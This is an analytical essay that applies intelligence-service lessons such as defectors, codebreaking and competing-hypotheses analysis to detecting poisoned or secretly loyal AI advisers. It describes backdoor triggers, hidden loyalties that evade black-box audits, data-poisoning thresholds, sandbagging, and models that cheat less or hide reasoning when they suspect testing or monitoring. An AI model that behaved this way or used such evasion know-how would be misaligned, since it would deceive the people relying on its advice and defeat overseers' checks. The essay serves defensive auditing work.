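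Changing a company's name can change the advice for good reasons, such as one company's record of missed deadlines. Testers can reduce this problem by supplying all the relevant history in the question and telling the adviser to use nothing else, or by adding invented companies for comparison. They also need enough pairs of questions. Suppose the advice changes in 20 pairs, and 16 of the changes favour country A. If the adviser had no bias, a split at least that favourable to A would occur only about 0.6% of the time. A tester who ran the same check on 50 countries would still expect about 0.3 false alarms at least this large.

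Paired questions could work very well on the *ToxScreen* models that disparage a named person. Depending on the model, 55 to 100% of the answers that discussed this person were negative, compared with at most 3% of answers to prompts without the person. A tester who included the right name could see the difference with little or no statistical analysis, but it is difficult to know whom to include.

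Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much this knowledge matters. They trained models of three sizes to be loyal to one politician. When a user already held extreme views, the models encouraged the user to act on them in about 70% of new conversations where doing so would help this politician, but in at most 1% where it would help another politician.

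Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of exposing the model's loyalty through conversation alone, from asking directly to writing the first words of the model's reply. None worked when the auditor did not know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, the most successful combination of method and model exposed the loyalty in five of 30 answers (17%).

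When the auditor knew both the politician and the kind of user, substituting other politicians' names gave a usable paired test. The loyalty appeared in 18% of answers about the real beneficiary, compared with 4 to 8% for four other politicians. An automated version in which the auditor knew only the name found no meaningful difference. The untrained models were also a useful control, because a tester without them could have accused a clean model. In one set of automated audits where the auditor had full knowledge, the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of cases.

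The choice of comparison names also affects the result. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by phrases about Joe Biden, and found that phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama could also set it off, up to 97% of the time. A tester who compared only these three would have seen little difference and might have concluded that the model was even-handed. It would be safer to include names both close to and far from the suspected beneficiary.

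### Removing one document at a time

When an adviser consults documents before answering, testers can repeat the question, leaving out a different document each time. Suppose an adviser reads 20 reports and recommends delaying a convoy. If the recommendation changes only when report 13 is missing, the testers know which report to trace to its origin. The change in the recommendation doesn't prove that the report is false, because the best report may be the only one that mentions an ambush.

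Language models often vary their answers even when the input stays the same, so a changed recommendation may not be due to the removed report. If the adviser repeats its recommendation 90% of the time with nothing removed, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 single removals will appear to change it. Asking ten times with each report removed makes the pattern much clearer and takes 200 runs, which is little effort for a decision that matters.

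An adversary can defeat a test that removes one document at a time by planting two forged reports that agree, because the second still supports the advice when the first is gone. Twenty documents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so testing every combination soon takes a lot of work. Removing documents by origin is more practical. If eight of the 20 come from one news network, testers can remove all eight at once.

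Asking the question with no documents also helps. If the adviser still recommends the delay and gives the same reason, the cause may lie in the model's weights or its standing instructions, and removing documents cannot reveal anything more about those.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose an adviser gives bad advice in a random share r of cases. The chance of seeing at least one bad answer in n tests is:

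P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of catching at least one bad answer, the number of tests must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r), where r is the proportion of answers that are bad. This is roughly 3 / r. If one answer in a thousand is bad, 2,995 tests are needed. This assumes that the checkers recognise every bad answer. If they miss half of them, the number of tests rises to 5,990.

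Passing 2,995 tests shows only that the rate of bad advice is probably below one in a thousand. An adviser that answers 100,000 questions a day could still give nearly 100 bad answers in that time. That may be tolerable if the errors are accidental and spread over many subjects.

The formula does not apply when an adversary has chosen the trigger, because the bad cases are no longer random. If the trigger is the name of an operation that does not exist yet, neither three thousand tests nor three million will produce a bad answer, even though every question may contain the trigger once the operation begins.

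If the trigger is a subject that testers can guess, targeted questions work better than a random sample. Suppose an adviser slants half of its answers about one strait, and the strait comes up in one of every 10,000 routine questions. A random sample of 3,000 questions has a 26% chance of including the strait and a 14% chance of catching a slanted answer. Ten questions written about the strait have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one, provided that the checkers can recognise a slant. Where the model's files are available, testers can also search the model for triggers, which covers some cases that both random and targeted questions would miss.

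### The auditing games

In 2025, a team led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden aim, as described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to secretly pursue high scores from the automated systems that grade its answers during training. The model had learned from planted documents that these systems gave higher scores to answers with odd features, such as chocolate in recipes, and it included those features even when they made its answers worse. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

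Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not find the aim in the three days allowed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams is a very small sample. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was the restricted team. In a related game, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. Access to the model's answers alone was not enough there either.

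Games with human teams are slow, and no team can play the same game twice. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI agent investigate them. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

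The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied text openings, had the suspect model continue them, and gave the agent all the results. Tools that read the suspect model's internal state helped with some models but did worse overall than the best text-only tools. This result seems to conflict with the 2025 game, but the restricted team in that game also had no training data, and the model was different.

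Success also depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. The agent did best with models that had learned it from documents describing the behaviour. It did worst, averaging 22% across all the tools, with models that had learned it from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing. An intelligence service will not know which kind it faces, so a good score on the easy models would be a poor guide to how well the agent would do in practice.

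The model that flattered Anthropic's researchers shows how the methods can work together. Conversation rarely exposed the flattery. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who claimed to work for Anthropic, which gave the agent the name that Lamerton and Roger's auditors lacked. The agent then ran what was in effect a paired test, asking similar questions as users from different companies, and saw the favouritism. In the two versions with weaker training against confessing, the agent found the behaviour in 15 and 14 of 16 runs.

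Additional evidence sometimes misled the agent. One tool altered a model's internal state to make it more honest, but the altered models often produced false confessions. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22%. Human interrogators have long made the same mistake by believing false confessions given under pressure.

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the main results do not show how often the agent would accuse a clean one, and that rate matters for intelligence work. The agent also gets ten guesses per run, which is generous. If a security officer gave a minister ten theories about what was wrong with an adviser, and one was correct, the minister would still not know whether to keep using it.

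### Sources that recognise a test

All of these tests are less informative if the source behaves differently when someone is checking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), states that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

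That number measures how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, not how well it could tell tests from real use. If it also raised the possibility in 90% of its real work, doing so would give almost no information about whether it was being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's tendency to distinguish tests from real use separately from its ability to do so. Recognising a test also doesn't necessarily change what a model does.

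cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, presses this last point. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state connected its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

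In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, then repeated it with one extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The comparison is still a good example for other testers because it changes one thing and measures how the model's behavior changes.

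Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. Reading a model's written reasoning will probably reveal less of this recognition over time. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning once they knew they were being monitored, and recent models can leave specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to.

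### A poisoned model with no plan of its own

A double agent's controllers recognise a trap because they are looking for one, but the simplest poisoned models do nothing comparable. If the trigger appears in a test question, such a model produces the bad output whether or not its response also identifies the question as a likely test. The 96% finding is therefore mostly irrelevant to these models, which behave well in testing because nobody typed the trigger.

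Recognizing a test could still matter in three situations. First, an attacker might use the difference between testing and real use as the trigger. One of the *ToxScreen* triggers is a statement of the year, and a model tested in one year and used in the next would pass without having to recognize the test. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that rely on a model's grasp of its own situation the most dangerous kind in practice, but did not test them. Such triggers would become more reliable as models get better at telling a test from real work.

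A model might also have learned a loyalty instead of a fixed response. The models that Lamerton and Roger built reacted to a kind of person and a kind of benefit, which is more flexible than reacting to a password. A more capable model with a broader loyalty might recognize a test question and answer it honestly, as the officers behind a double agent would. Nobody has shown this in a poisoned military adviser, but a tester cannot assume that the attacker chose the simplest design.

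Finally, if a clean model is more careful when it suspects a test, its baseline error rate will be too low, and its ordinary mistakes in real use may then look like sabotage. Testers can check for this by rerunning questions that staff asked last month, with the same documents and instructions, and comparing the new answers with the original ones. They can also add a line announcing a test to half of the questions, as peralice did. War, the situation an attacker would care about most, is much harder to rehearse. It changes the questions, the documents and the number of people asking all at once, and a capable model might still recognise a staff exercise that copied it closely enough to set off a backdoor.

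## Evidence from inside: codebreaking, defectors and data provenance

A test for deception can fail because the deceiver prepared for it or because nobody thought of the right question. Both problems matter much less when an investigator can read the deceiver's files or talk to one of his officers. Such sources exposed several of the largest known Cold War deceptions, after the CIA had accepted false reports for years.

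### The Cuban officer who drove to Vienna

On 6 June 1987, Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer stationed in Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and surrendered to American diplomats. According to Anderson and Van Atta's *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*, his most damaging claim was that nearly every spy the CIA had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961 was a double agent working for Fidel Castro. The CIA had passed these agents' fabrications to three presidents. Aspillaga had supervised such agents for about a dozen years.

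*Castro's Secrets*, Coffey's (2012) review of a book by the former CIA analyst Brian Latell, puts the number of controlled agents at more than four dozen. When Cuban officers learned that the CIA was interested in somebody, they tried to recruit that person first. According to MercoPress (2012), Castro preferred young people without a university education, whom he thought enthusiastic and easy to mould. One defector told Latell that 95% of Cuba's agents worked without pay, which must have made them hard to win back with money.

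Some people doubted Aspillaga. A former US counterintelligence official told the Miami Herald that Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a senior intelligence officer, and compared him to Golitsyn, whose warnings had set the CIA against Nosenko. Cuba had a possible motive to send a false defector. If the CIA's agents had been genuine, a convincing officer who called them frauds might have persuaded the agency to drop them.

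Cuba's response makes this unlikely. That summer, Cuban television ran a series in which double agents described how they had fooled the CIA. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* counts 27 of them, shown with their secret CIA radio and camera equipment, and Coffey adds that Cuba broadcast film of CIA officers at the places where they left material for their agents. Genuine spies would more probably have been in prison. In the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim*, US officials dismissed the series as an attempt to endanger American diplomats and distract from the defection. Cuba may have shown the material for those reasons, but it could still be accurate.

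The broadcasts confirmed only about half of the agents. For the others, the public evidence is Aspillaga's word and a statement by CIA sources that his names and dates checked out. He also offered to name 350 Cuban agents abroad, which would have been a large loss for Cuba to accept to support a false defector. However, Time reported that he would wait until those agents had had time to get home, which makes the offer weaker evidence that he was genuine.

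### Two more networks, and a false defector

The CIA did no better in East Germany. The Free Beacon's article summarises research by Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, who counted nearly 100 false recruits in Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote after the country's collapse that every CIA agent there had either worked for his side from the start or switched to it later. Wolf had reason to boast, and Fischer had once sued the CIA over his treatment there. But Robert Gates, a former CIA director, also said double agents in Cuba and East Germany had duped the agency.

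The Soviet case came to light after the 1994 arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA counterintelligence officer who had been spying for Moscow. Ames had helped the KGB identify the CIA's agents, and the KGB then sent the agency a mix of true and false information through agents it controlled. In 1995 the CIA admitted that since 1986 it had issued 35 reports based on information from double agents and 60 more based on sources it suspected Moscow of controlling.

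In all three countries, the decisive evidence came from inside, through a defector, the memoirs of former enemies and the arrest of a spy. It took about a quarter of a century to emerge in Cuba and longer in East Germany. The CIA had defended its false agents by pointing out that they had supplied some good intelligence, but controllers who wanted their agents to be believed would be expected to let them do that.

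These cases do not show that inside access exposes most deceptions, because nobody can count the ones that remain hidden and other methods have also worked. Photographs revealed the Soviet missiles in Cuba and the bunkers near Moscow, and Marks caught a German radio operator through his messages. Inside evidence seems to matter most when the deceiver controls every source of one kind, since comparing those sources then reveals nothing.

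An inside source can also be part of the deception. In 1987, the year Aspillaga defected, the KGB sent Aleksandr Zhomov to the CIA with an offer to explain how Moscow had caught the agency's spies. The CIA paid him an estimated $1 million. Fischer believes Zhomov's task was to protect Ames. Unlike Aspillaga, whose news embarrassed the CIA, Zhomov offered the answer it most wanted.

### Penkovsky's documents

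Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, photographed thousands of pages of secret documents for the CIA and British intelligence in 1961 and 1962. Bruce notes that at least two of the documents dealt with concealing mobile missiles. The CIA attributed its translation of a related Soviet article, *Some Problems of Camouflaging Primary Siting Areas of Missile Troops* (1962), only to a "reliable source". The agency later released the translation in the same collection as a history of Penkovsky's material, so the article probably came from him too.

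The article listed features that could reveal a missile site in American photographs, including launch pads of a standard shape, roads with wide bends and dead ends, and new cuttings through forests for fences and power lines. It then recommended disguises, such as dummy haystacks on the launch pads, trees in tubs, and garlands that made boiler chimneys look like tall trees. Troops were also supposed to imitate the activity expected around each dummy. A photo interpreter who had read the article would know which features the Soviets were trying to hide, and might look more closely at a haystack with no farm activity around it.

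The list of tasks also included misleading the enemy through his own secret agents. This was a reason to doubt any agent who reported on missile sites, though it did not show which agents, if any, were false.

Penkovsky's documents remained useful long after his arrest in 1962 and execution the next year. Parkinson (1972), in *Penkovskiy's Legacy and Strategic Research*, describes a CIA analyst's work on two Soviet documents, written a decade apart, that gave conflicting views of how to fight a war in Europe. The older one, from Penkovsky, relied on nuclear strikes and left the army little to do. The rest of his collection showed that most senior officers had rejected that idea, and the newer document was consistent with their position. Without that context, the older document might have looked like the established Soviet view.

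Old documents could serve as a check because Soviet military practice changed slowly and nobody in Moscow could alter the copies the CIA already held. When other sources reported in August 1968 that missile crews were doing certain work on their SS-4s, the CIA used Penkovsky's material to interpret that work and concluded that part of the force had gone to a higher state of readiness. The check could still fail, because after Penkovsky's arrest Soviet officers could estimate what he had copied and make any later forgery agree with it.

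The documents described how the Soviet Union hid missiles, but not where it would send them next. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) quotes an official review that called the deployment in Cuba a "near-total intelligence surprise". Soviet doctrine preferred wooded sites, but Cuba had few suitable woods. The troops did not try to hide the missiles from the air until President Kennedy had announced their discovery, so someone searching the island for the disguises in the manual would have been looking for the wrong signs.

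Penkovsky's material helped analysts interpret the U-2's photographs of the sites. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, the CIA officer Joseph Bulik credits him with basic information about the layout of Soviet missile sites. How much this affected the crisis is disputed. Fischer rejects the popular claim that it bought Kennedy time, telling SPYSCAPE's *Cuban Missile Crisis* that some missiles were ready two days before the Americans found the first site.

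The CIA also had to consider whether Penkovsky was still free. Sidney Graybeal, one of its missile analysts, recalled in another National Security Archive interview that the photographed manuals were clearly authentic, but that some later reports seemed more routine and less useful. He and his superior warned the officer in charge of the case that the Soviets might have caught Penkovsky and be feeding information through him. Graybeal says hindsight proved them right to worry. Dull reports alone are weak evidence of capture, since even a loyal spy may run out of good documents to photograph.

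### What the deceiver learns about the target

While a defector shows the target what the deceiver is doing, codebreaking during the Second World War showed the British, who were the deceivers, what their target believed. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park began reading the hand ciphers of German military intelligence in 1940 and its Enigma messages in December 1941. When a double agent in the Double Cross system sent a false report to his handler in Madrid, the handler usually passed it to Berlin by radio. By reading these messages, the British learned whether he had forwarded the report, what he thought of the agent and which parts of the report Berlin doubted. They could then correct the story in the agent's next letter.

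The Allies were also reading the messages of Hiroshi Oshima, Japan's ambassador in Berlin. In late May 1944, Hitler told Oshima that the Allies had about 80 divisions in Britain, far more than they had, and that he expected the main attack across the Strait of Dover after diversionary landings elsewhere. The Allies decoded Oshima's account before D-Day, so they knew that Hitler believed the central claims of their deception.

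A deceiver who can see whether a story is believed has a better chance of success, because he can replace one that fails. Suppose he has four possible stories, each with an independent 25% chance of being believed. If he has to choose one and never learns the result, his chance of success is 25%. If he can see each failure in time to try another story, his chance rises to 68% (1 − 0.75⁴).

Germany could therefore have weakened the deception by using ciphers the British could not read, even without identifying any false agents. The British would then have had to judge their success from the questions the Germans asked and the movements of German troops, and would probably have taken fewer risks.

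Cuba exploited similar knowledge in 1962. Hansen cites a former Cuban intelligence officer who said his service had held back some 17,000 letters mentioning Soviet troops and missiles, then let them reach Miami in late September. Cuban planners also leaked accurate information through exile groups. They expected the CIA to ignore both because it had received so many wild stories from similar sources, and the CIA did ignore both. The former officer's account was the only one of its kind when Hansen wrote. If it is right, the CIA would have been safer had Cuba not known which sources the agency distrusted.

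US intelligence eventually treated this as a general problem. Bruce describes a 1998 national estimate on denial and deception by ten states. One of its main findings was that foreign governments were learning more about American intelligence and using that knowledge to defeat it. The plan that followed in 2000 made security and counterintelligence part of the work against deception.

An organisation with an AI adviser can apply the same defence. It can keep secret which model it uses for which subjects, arrange for the supplier not to retain its questions, and avoid announcing which answers its analysts have rejected. An attacker could then learn only from public versions of the model and from the organisation's visible actions.

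This kind of secrecy limits an attack but does not detect one. Because of it, independent researchers and other agencies that use the same adviser, who might be able to help, may never hear that it gave strange answers. An organisation could reduce this problem by sharing its findings privately with other users and the supplier.

### The Common Crawl audit

For an AI adviser, the nearest equivalent of the deceiver's files is the material that went into the model. Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and who has changed it. A good record lets an investigator trace a suspicious example to a website or a contractor and find everything else from the same source. It does not establish that the data are true, since a record can be accurate about a page having come from the public web on a certain day even if the page is propaganda.

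*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) shows how much an outsider can learn from public records. It comes from DFRLab, the Atlantic Council lab whose search of the Common Crawl web archive Ginsberg described. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 English-language pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release of the archive contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up about 0.002% of it.

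The researchers then looked for signs that a model had learned such material. They gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had not been fine-tuned, the opening sentence of a known article and compared its continuation with the original. The results varied widely.

| Material | In Common Crawl | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda pages | About 40,000 by November 2025 | Not tested at scale, because most appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023 |
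| An article by the Russian broadcaster RT about "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Nearly the whole text |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Nothing |
| Articles from the pro-China Glassbridge network | Many pages, but no article text in those the researchers checked | Nothing |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, of a kind that Glassbridge sites carry | Readable text | Nearly the whole text |

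The model had recited an RT article and a press release, but the Breaking Defense article that reported this audit did not distinguish between these results, so a reader could conclude that the model had recited Pravda's propaganda. Press releases usually appear on many websites, so the model may have learned this one from a copy with no connection to Glassbridge.

The Doppelgänger result is the most useful for judging the rest. The archive held thousands of Doppelgänger pages, but the model reproduced none of those the researchers tested. Meta removes duplicates and filters its data for quality, which may have excluded these pages. The model might also have learned from some of them without being able to recite them. DFRLab accepts that a page's presence in Common Crawl does not prove that any model trained on it, but its evidence does not establish its claim that the Pravda pages will "almost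 certainly" skew future models.

A published audit shows propagandists which of their sites reached the archive, but it also shows developers what to remove, which DFRLab recommends doing before training. Publishing is probably worthwhile while few developers check their data for such material, since most would otherwise not know there was a problem.

### Screening the data before training

Removing pages from a known network is fairly easy because someone has already listed its addresses, but finding poisoned examples from an unknown source is much harder. Hershkovitz concludes that screening tools have difficulty detecting examples designed to look valid. He is no more confident about checking the finished model, because the checks are expensive and may miss a small distortion in an important place. He recommends several layers of defence, with controls on provenance from the time a dataset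 is created.

Even so, screening training data can reveal tampering that questioning the model misses. Lamerton and Roger found that audits detected nothing when the auditor did not know whom the model secretly favoured, but screening the training data identified poisoned examples.

False alarms also matter less at this stage. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a screening program flags 90% of the poisoned documents and 1% of the clean ones. It will flag 225 poisoned documents and about 9,998 clean ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are right, far too few to justify accusing a supplier. But the developer can discard everything flagged, which removes 90% of the poisoned documents and only 1% of the clean ones.

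The 25 poisoned documents that remain may be too few to matter. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a simple backdoor, but 250 were enough. An attacker who expected the screening could plant more. Discarding data can also do harm if the program often flags a particular subject. If a developer removed most pages about a small disputed region, the model might learn about it mainly from propaganda the program had missed.

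A clean screening result covers only the collection that someone screened, and not data added later or a replaced model file.

### Signed files, supplier checks and insiders

A digital signature can show whether anyone has replaced the model file. The developer computes a short string from the file, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. The developer then signs the hash with a secret key, and the buyer checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the file is the one the key's owner signed, but not that the model was free of poisoning when they signed it.

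Ordinary software has shipped with malicious code under a genuine signature. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian foreign intelligence, had inserted malicious code into an update to SolarWinds' network management program before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update.

Before signing, a buyer can ask the supplier which public model the adviser started from, who labelled the training examples, which contractors had access, and who can edit the standing instructions. The answers show who could have tampered with the adviser, but cannot rule out that someone did. Ames worked in counterintelligence, the part of the CIA responsible for catching spies, and still spied for Moscow for years.

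An insider may be able to say who tampered with a model and why, which cannot be learned by scanning the model's weights. Suppose an employee of a data contractor reports that a colleague added 300 false examples on 14 March. The supplier can compare that day's data with a backup, check who was logged in, and retrain the model without the suspect examples to see whether its answers change. The report is valuable mainly because the supplier then knows where to look. If the records do not support the report, the employee may be mistaken or lying, or somebody may have altered the records.

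Organisations cannot ensure that such a person exists, but they can make it easier and safer to come forward. They also need a way to handle false reports. These may come from an employee with a grudge, or from an informant sent by an adversary to discredit a sound adviser, as CIA sceptics feared Cuba had done with Aspillaga. The CIA's treatment of Nosenko shows the danger of punishing an informant before checking the story.

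### Who can see inside

Most of this evidence is available only to people with access that the user of an AI adviser usually lacks.

| Position | What it can examine | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | The training data, the weights and its own access records | The truth of billions of web pages, and the honesty of its staff and contractors |
| Supplier that adapts a public model | The weights and its own additional training data | The original training data |
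| Buyer that runs the model on its own computers | The weights, the standing instructions and the documents the adviser reads | The training data |
| Buyer of a closed model | Its own questions, the answers and any documents it provides | The training data, the weights and usually the standing instructions |

The buyer of a closed model is in roughly the position the CIA was in with the defector Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled and the CIA could not question. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the only team that failed had the same restricted access as such a buyer.

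Such a buyer can ask the supplier to admit an inspector. Suppliers will be reluctant to show customers their training data, for commercial and legal reasons. They might, however, accept a cleared specialist who reports only on agreed questions, as Robertson did when he examined Jones's files on the V-1. The buyer would then depend on the inspector's competence and on the supplier having shown the inspector everything. A defence ministry may have enough bargaining power to demand such an inspection, but a small agency probably does not.

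In Breaking Defense, Ginsberg proposes a stricter rule that officials should not trust a model's answers where accuracy matters unless they can verify what it was trained on. Taken literally, this would exclude almost every large language model, because even the developer cannot vouch for each page of a web archive. Hershkovitz's aim is more achievable. He assumes that some poisoning will happen, and wants organisations to know where their data came from, how far to trust them and what to do when that trust proves misplaced.

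A buyer who cannot see inside the model can still record, for each important answer, the question, the date, the model version and the documents the adviser consulted. The buyer cannot detect manipulation from these records alone, but can use them to identify suspect answers if an insider later reveals it. In 1995, the CIA could identify 95 reports that had come from controlled or suspect sources, and so could tell readers which to doubt. An organisation that discovers after two years that its adviser was poisoned will likewise need to identify every decision that relied on it.

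## Competing hypotheses and dedicated counterdeception staff

When an organisation suspects its AI adviser, more than one explanation will usually fit the evidence. A strange answer could come from poisoning, a faulty sensor or an ordinary mistake. Intelligence services have the same problem with human sources, and their best-known method for dealing with it is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) presents ACH as a way to correct analysts' common habit of picking the explanation they find most likely, looking for evidence that supports it, and stopping when they have enough.

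### The eight steps

The analyst first lists every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds, and then lists the evidence for and against each one. This evidence includes the analyst's own assumptions and the absence of anything that should have appeared by now.

In the third step, which Heuer considers perhaps the most important, the analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then asks of each item whether it fits each hypothesis. Some items fit all of them. Heuer compares these to a fever, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but not which illness it is. In an invented example, analysts in 1993 ask whether Iraq will retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters. A public statement by Saddam Hussein doesn't help them, because he might say the same thing whatever he planned, but more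 frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents do, because they are more likely if an operation is coming.

Fourth, the analyst rewords the hypotheses where necessary and removes the useless evidence, keeping a list of it. Fifth, the analyst works down each column and tries to reject hypotheses. The most likely hypothesis is usually the one with the least evidence against it, since almost any reasonable idea has many facts in its favour. Sixth, the analyst rechecks the few items on which the conclusion depends. The last two steps are to report how likely all the hypotheses are and to write down which future events would change the conclusion, so that those events are harder to explain away if they happen.

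Heuer applied ACH in hindsight to India's nuclear tests of May 1998, which surprised the United States. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. With ACH, he argues, analysts would have had to consider that India was preparing a test and hiding it, and then ask whether they could expect to detect the preparations. That would probably have made them less confident, but it is easy to include the right hypothesis once the outcome is known.

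### Checklists for deception

In the sixth step, Heuer tells analysts to imagine themselves as the foreign deception planner and to consider motive, opportunity, means, costs and benefits. He and Randolph Pherson later published a longer checklist in *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, a manual that American and British services have used for training. The table gives the checklist's four headings, with a version of each for an AI adviser.

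| Heading | Asked about an opponent or a source | Asked about an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means | What would the opponent gain, and which channels could he use? | Who would gain from a slanted answer, and who can reach the training data, model files, documents or instructions? |
| Past practice | Has this opponent deceived people in a similar way before? | Has this state or group planted material for AI systems before? |
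| Manipulability of sources | Could the opponent control the source, and does the source see the facts directly? | Which of the documents and feeds that the adviser reads could an outsider alter? |
| Evaluation of evidence | Do the critical items check out, including translations, and is anything missing? | Does the raw material support the adviser's summary? |

The first three headings mostly show whether a deception is feasible. A hostile state nearly always has a motive, and anyone can publish on the web, so many sound AI advisers would look suspicious under them. The KGB had the motive, the means and the record to send a false defector, which is partly why the CIA misjudged Nosenko. These answers are most useful for estimating a base rate, while the fourth heading concerns the evidence in the particular case.

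Bruce credits ACH with exposing one real deception. In March 1990, Libya staged a fire at Rabta, where it made chemical weapons, and American intelligence reported the fire as real. An analyst who had recently taken the CIA's deception course worked out that Libyans had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres to make smoke and sent ambulances. The plant was still working. Smoke and ambulances would also fit a real fire, so the analyst's conclusion depended on details that a real fire would not produce, such as paint. This case shows the method working on a current intelligence problem, although one success cannot establish that the analyst would have missed the deception without ACH.

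### Midway from the Japanese side

Stech and Elsässer asked whether the method could have saved the Japanese navy at Midway in June 1942. Before the battle, Japanese planners considered three possibilities: the American fleet might be surprised and sail out to retake the island, be surprised and stay away, or know about the attack and be waiting. The planners raised and dismissed these possibilities one at a time, without comparing all of them against all the evidence, and their plan relied on the first.

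The Americans were in fact waiting, and they were using false radio traffic to make their carriers seem to be in the South-west Pacific. Japan had some signs of this. Nobody had sighted an American carrier in the South Pacific after 17 May, and the carriers had no obvious reason to be there. Patrols from Midway had extended their range from 500 to 700 miles.

An ordinary ACH table would have given only a mild warning. Stech and Elsässer counted nine items of evidence for the assumption behind the Japanese plan and nine against it. They counted ten items for the ambush hypothesis, seven against it and one uncertain.

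They then used a modified method, ACH-CD, in which the analyst estimates how likely each item of evidence is if a hypothesis is true and if it is false. They show why the second estimate is needed with the example of krypton gas, which could be a sign of a nuclear weapons programme but is also used by engineers to find pipeline leaks. Suppose the chance of a weapons programme is 10% beforehand, and inspectors would detect krypton 80% of the time with a programme and 40% of the time without one. Detecting it raises the chance of a programme only to 18%. A deceiver could also release the gas on purpose.

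In the Midway analysis, the ambush hypothesis started at a probability of 9% and the planners' favoured assumption at 70%. As evidence accumulated, the probability of an ambush rose to 10% in April, 70% in May and 98% by 3 June.

The final figure is uncertain, partly because Stech and Elsässer chose the probabilities in 2004, knowing how the battle had ended. To raise the probability of an ambush from 9% to 98%, the evidence as a whole has to be about 500 times as likely with an ambush as without one. Some items also overlap, since the lack of sightings and the lack of an objective both concern the same missing carriers. If the evidence were only 22 times as likely with an ambush (roughly the square root of 500), the result would be 69%, which would still have been a good reason to change the plan. However, some of the evidence dates from the first days of June, after the Japanese carriers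 had sailed in late May.

Stech and Elsässer also suggest that, as an experiment, Japan could have made a realistic feint towards New Guinea or Australia in late May, which might have revealed that the carriers had left the area.

### What the trials found

Intelligence services adopted ACH before anyone had tested it well. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, point out that a 2009 US government manual called it highly effective without citing any evidence. One early comparison, made in 2000 by Air Force sergeant Robert Folker, did find that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches (Federation of American Scientists, 2006).

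Later studies were less encouraging, though most were small. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) summarises several of them. In a study of 24 people, ACH reduced the tendency to favour evidence for an existing view, but only among those with no experience of analysis. The experienced participants had shown less of this bias to begin with. Another study had no comparison group because all nine groups of three students used ACH. Studies with 27 junior engineers found that ACH had no consistent advantage over two other techniques.

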